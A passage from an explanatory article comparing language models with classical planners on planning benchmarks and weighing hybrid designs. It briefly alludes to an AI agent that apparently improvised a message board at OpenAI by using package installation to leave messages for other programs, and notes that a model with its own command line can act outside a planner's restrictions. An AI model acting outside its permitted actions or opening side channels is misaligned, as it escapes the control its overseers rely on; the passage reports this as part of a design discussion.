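The older GPT-3.5 solved none. Newer models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what language models can do now. Results varied between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover problems, where the best planner solved 34.

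The case for a hybrid therefore depends less than it used to on the language model's inability to plan. The planner still needs far less computing power, since it ran on a single processor core while the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. It also offers stronger guarantees. Corrêa and colleagues note that a language model offers neither soundness nor completeness, and they relied on VAL to discard its invalid plans. The experiments did not test whether language models can translate tasks into formal language, since people had already written every domain and goal that way.

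A hybrid also loses some of what makes language-model agents useful. A planner can use only the actions and effects in its domain. If the entry for "install package" doesn't list leaving messages for other programs as an effect, the planner will never use it for that, so it could not have planned the message board at OpenAI. For the same reason, it can't improvise a legitimate repair that the engineers left out of the domain. This restriction offers protection only while every action goes through the planner. If the language model also has its own command line, it can act outside the domain, where the planner's guarantees don't apply.
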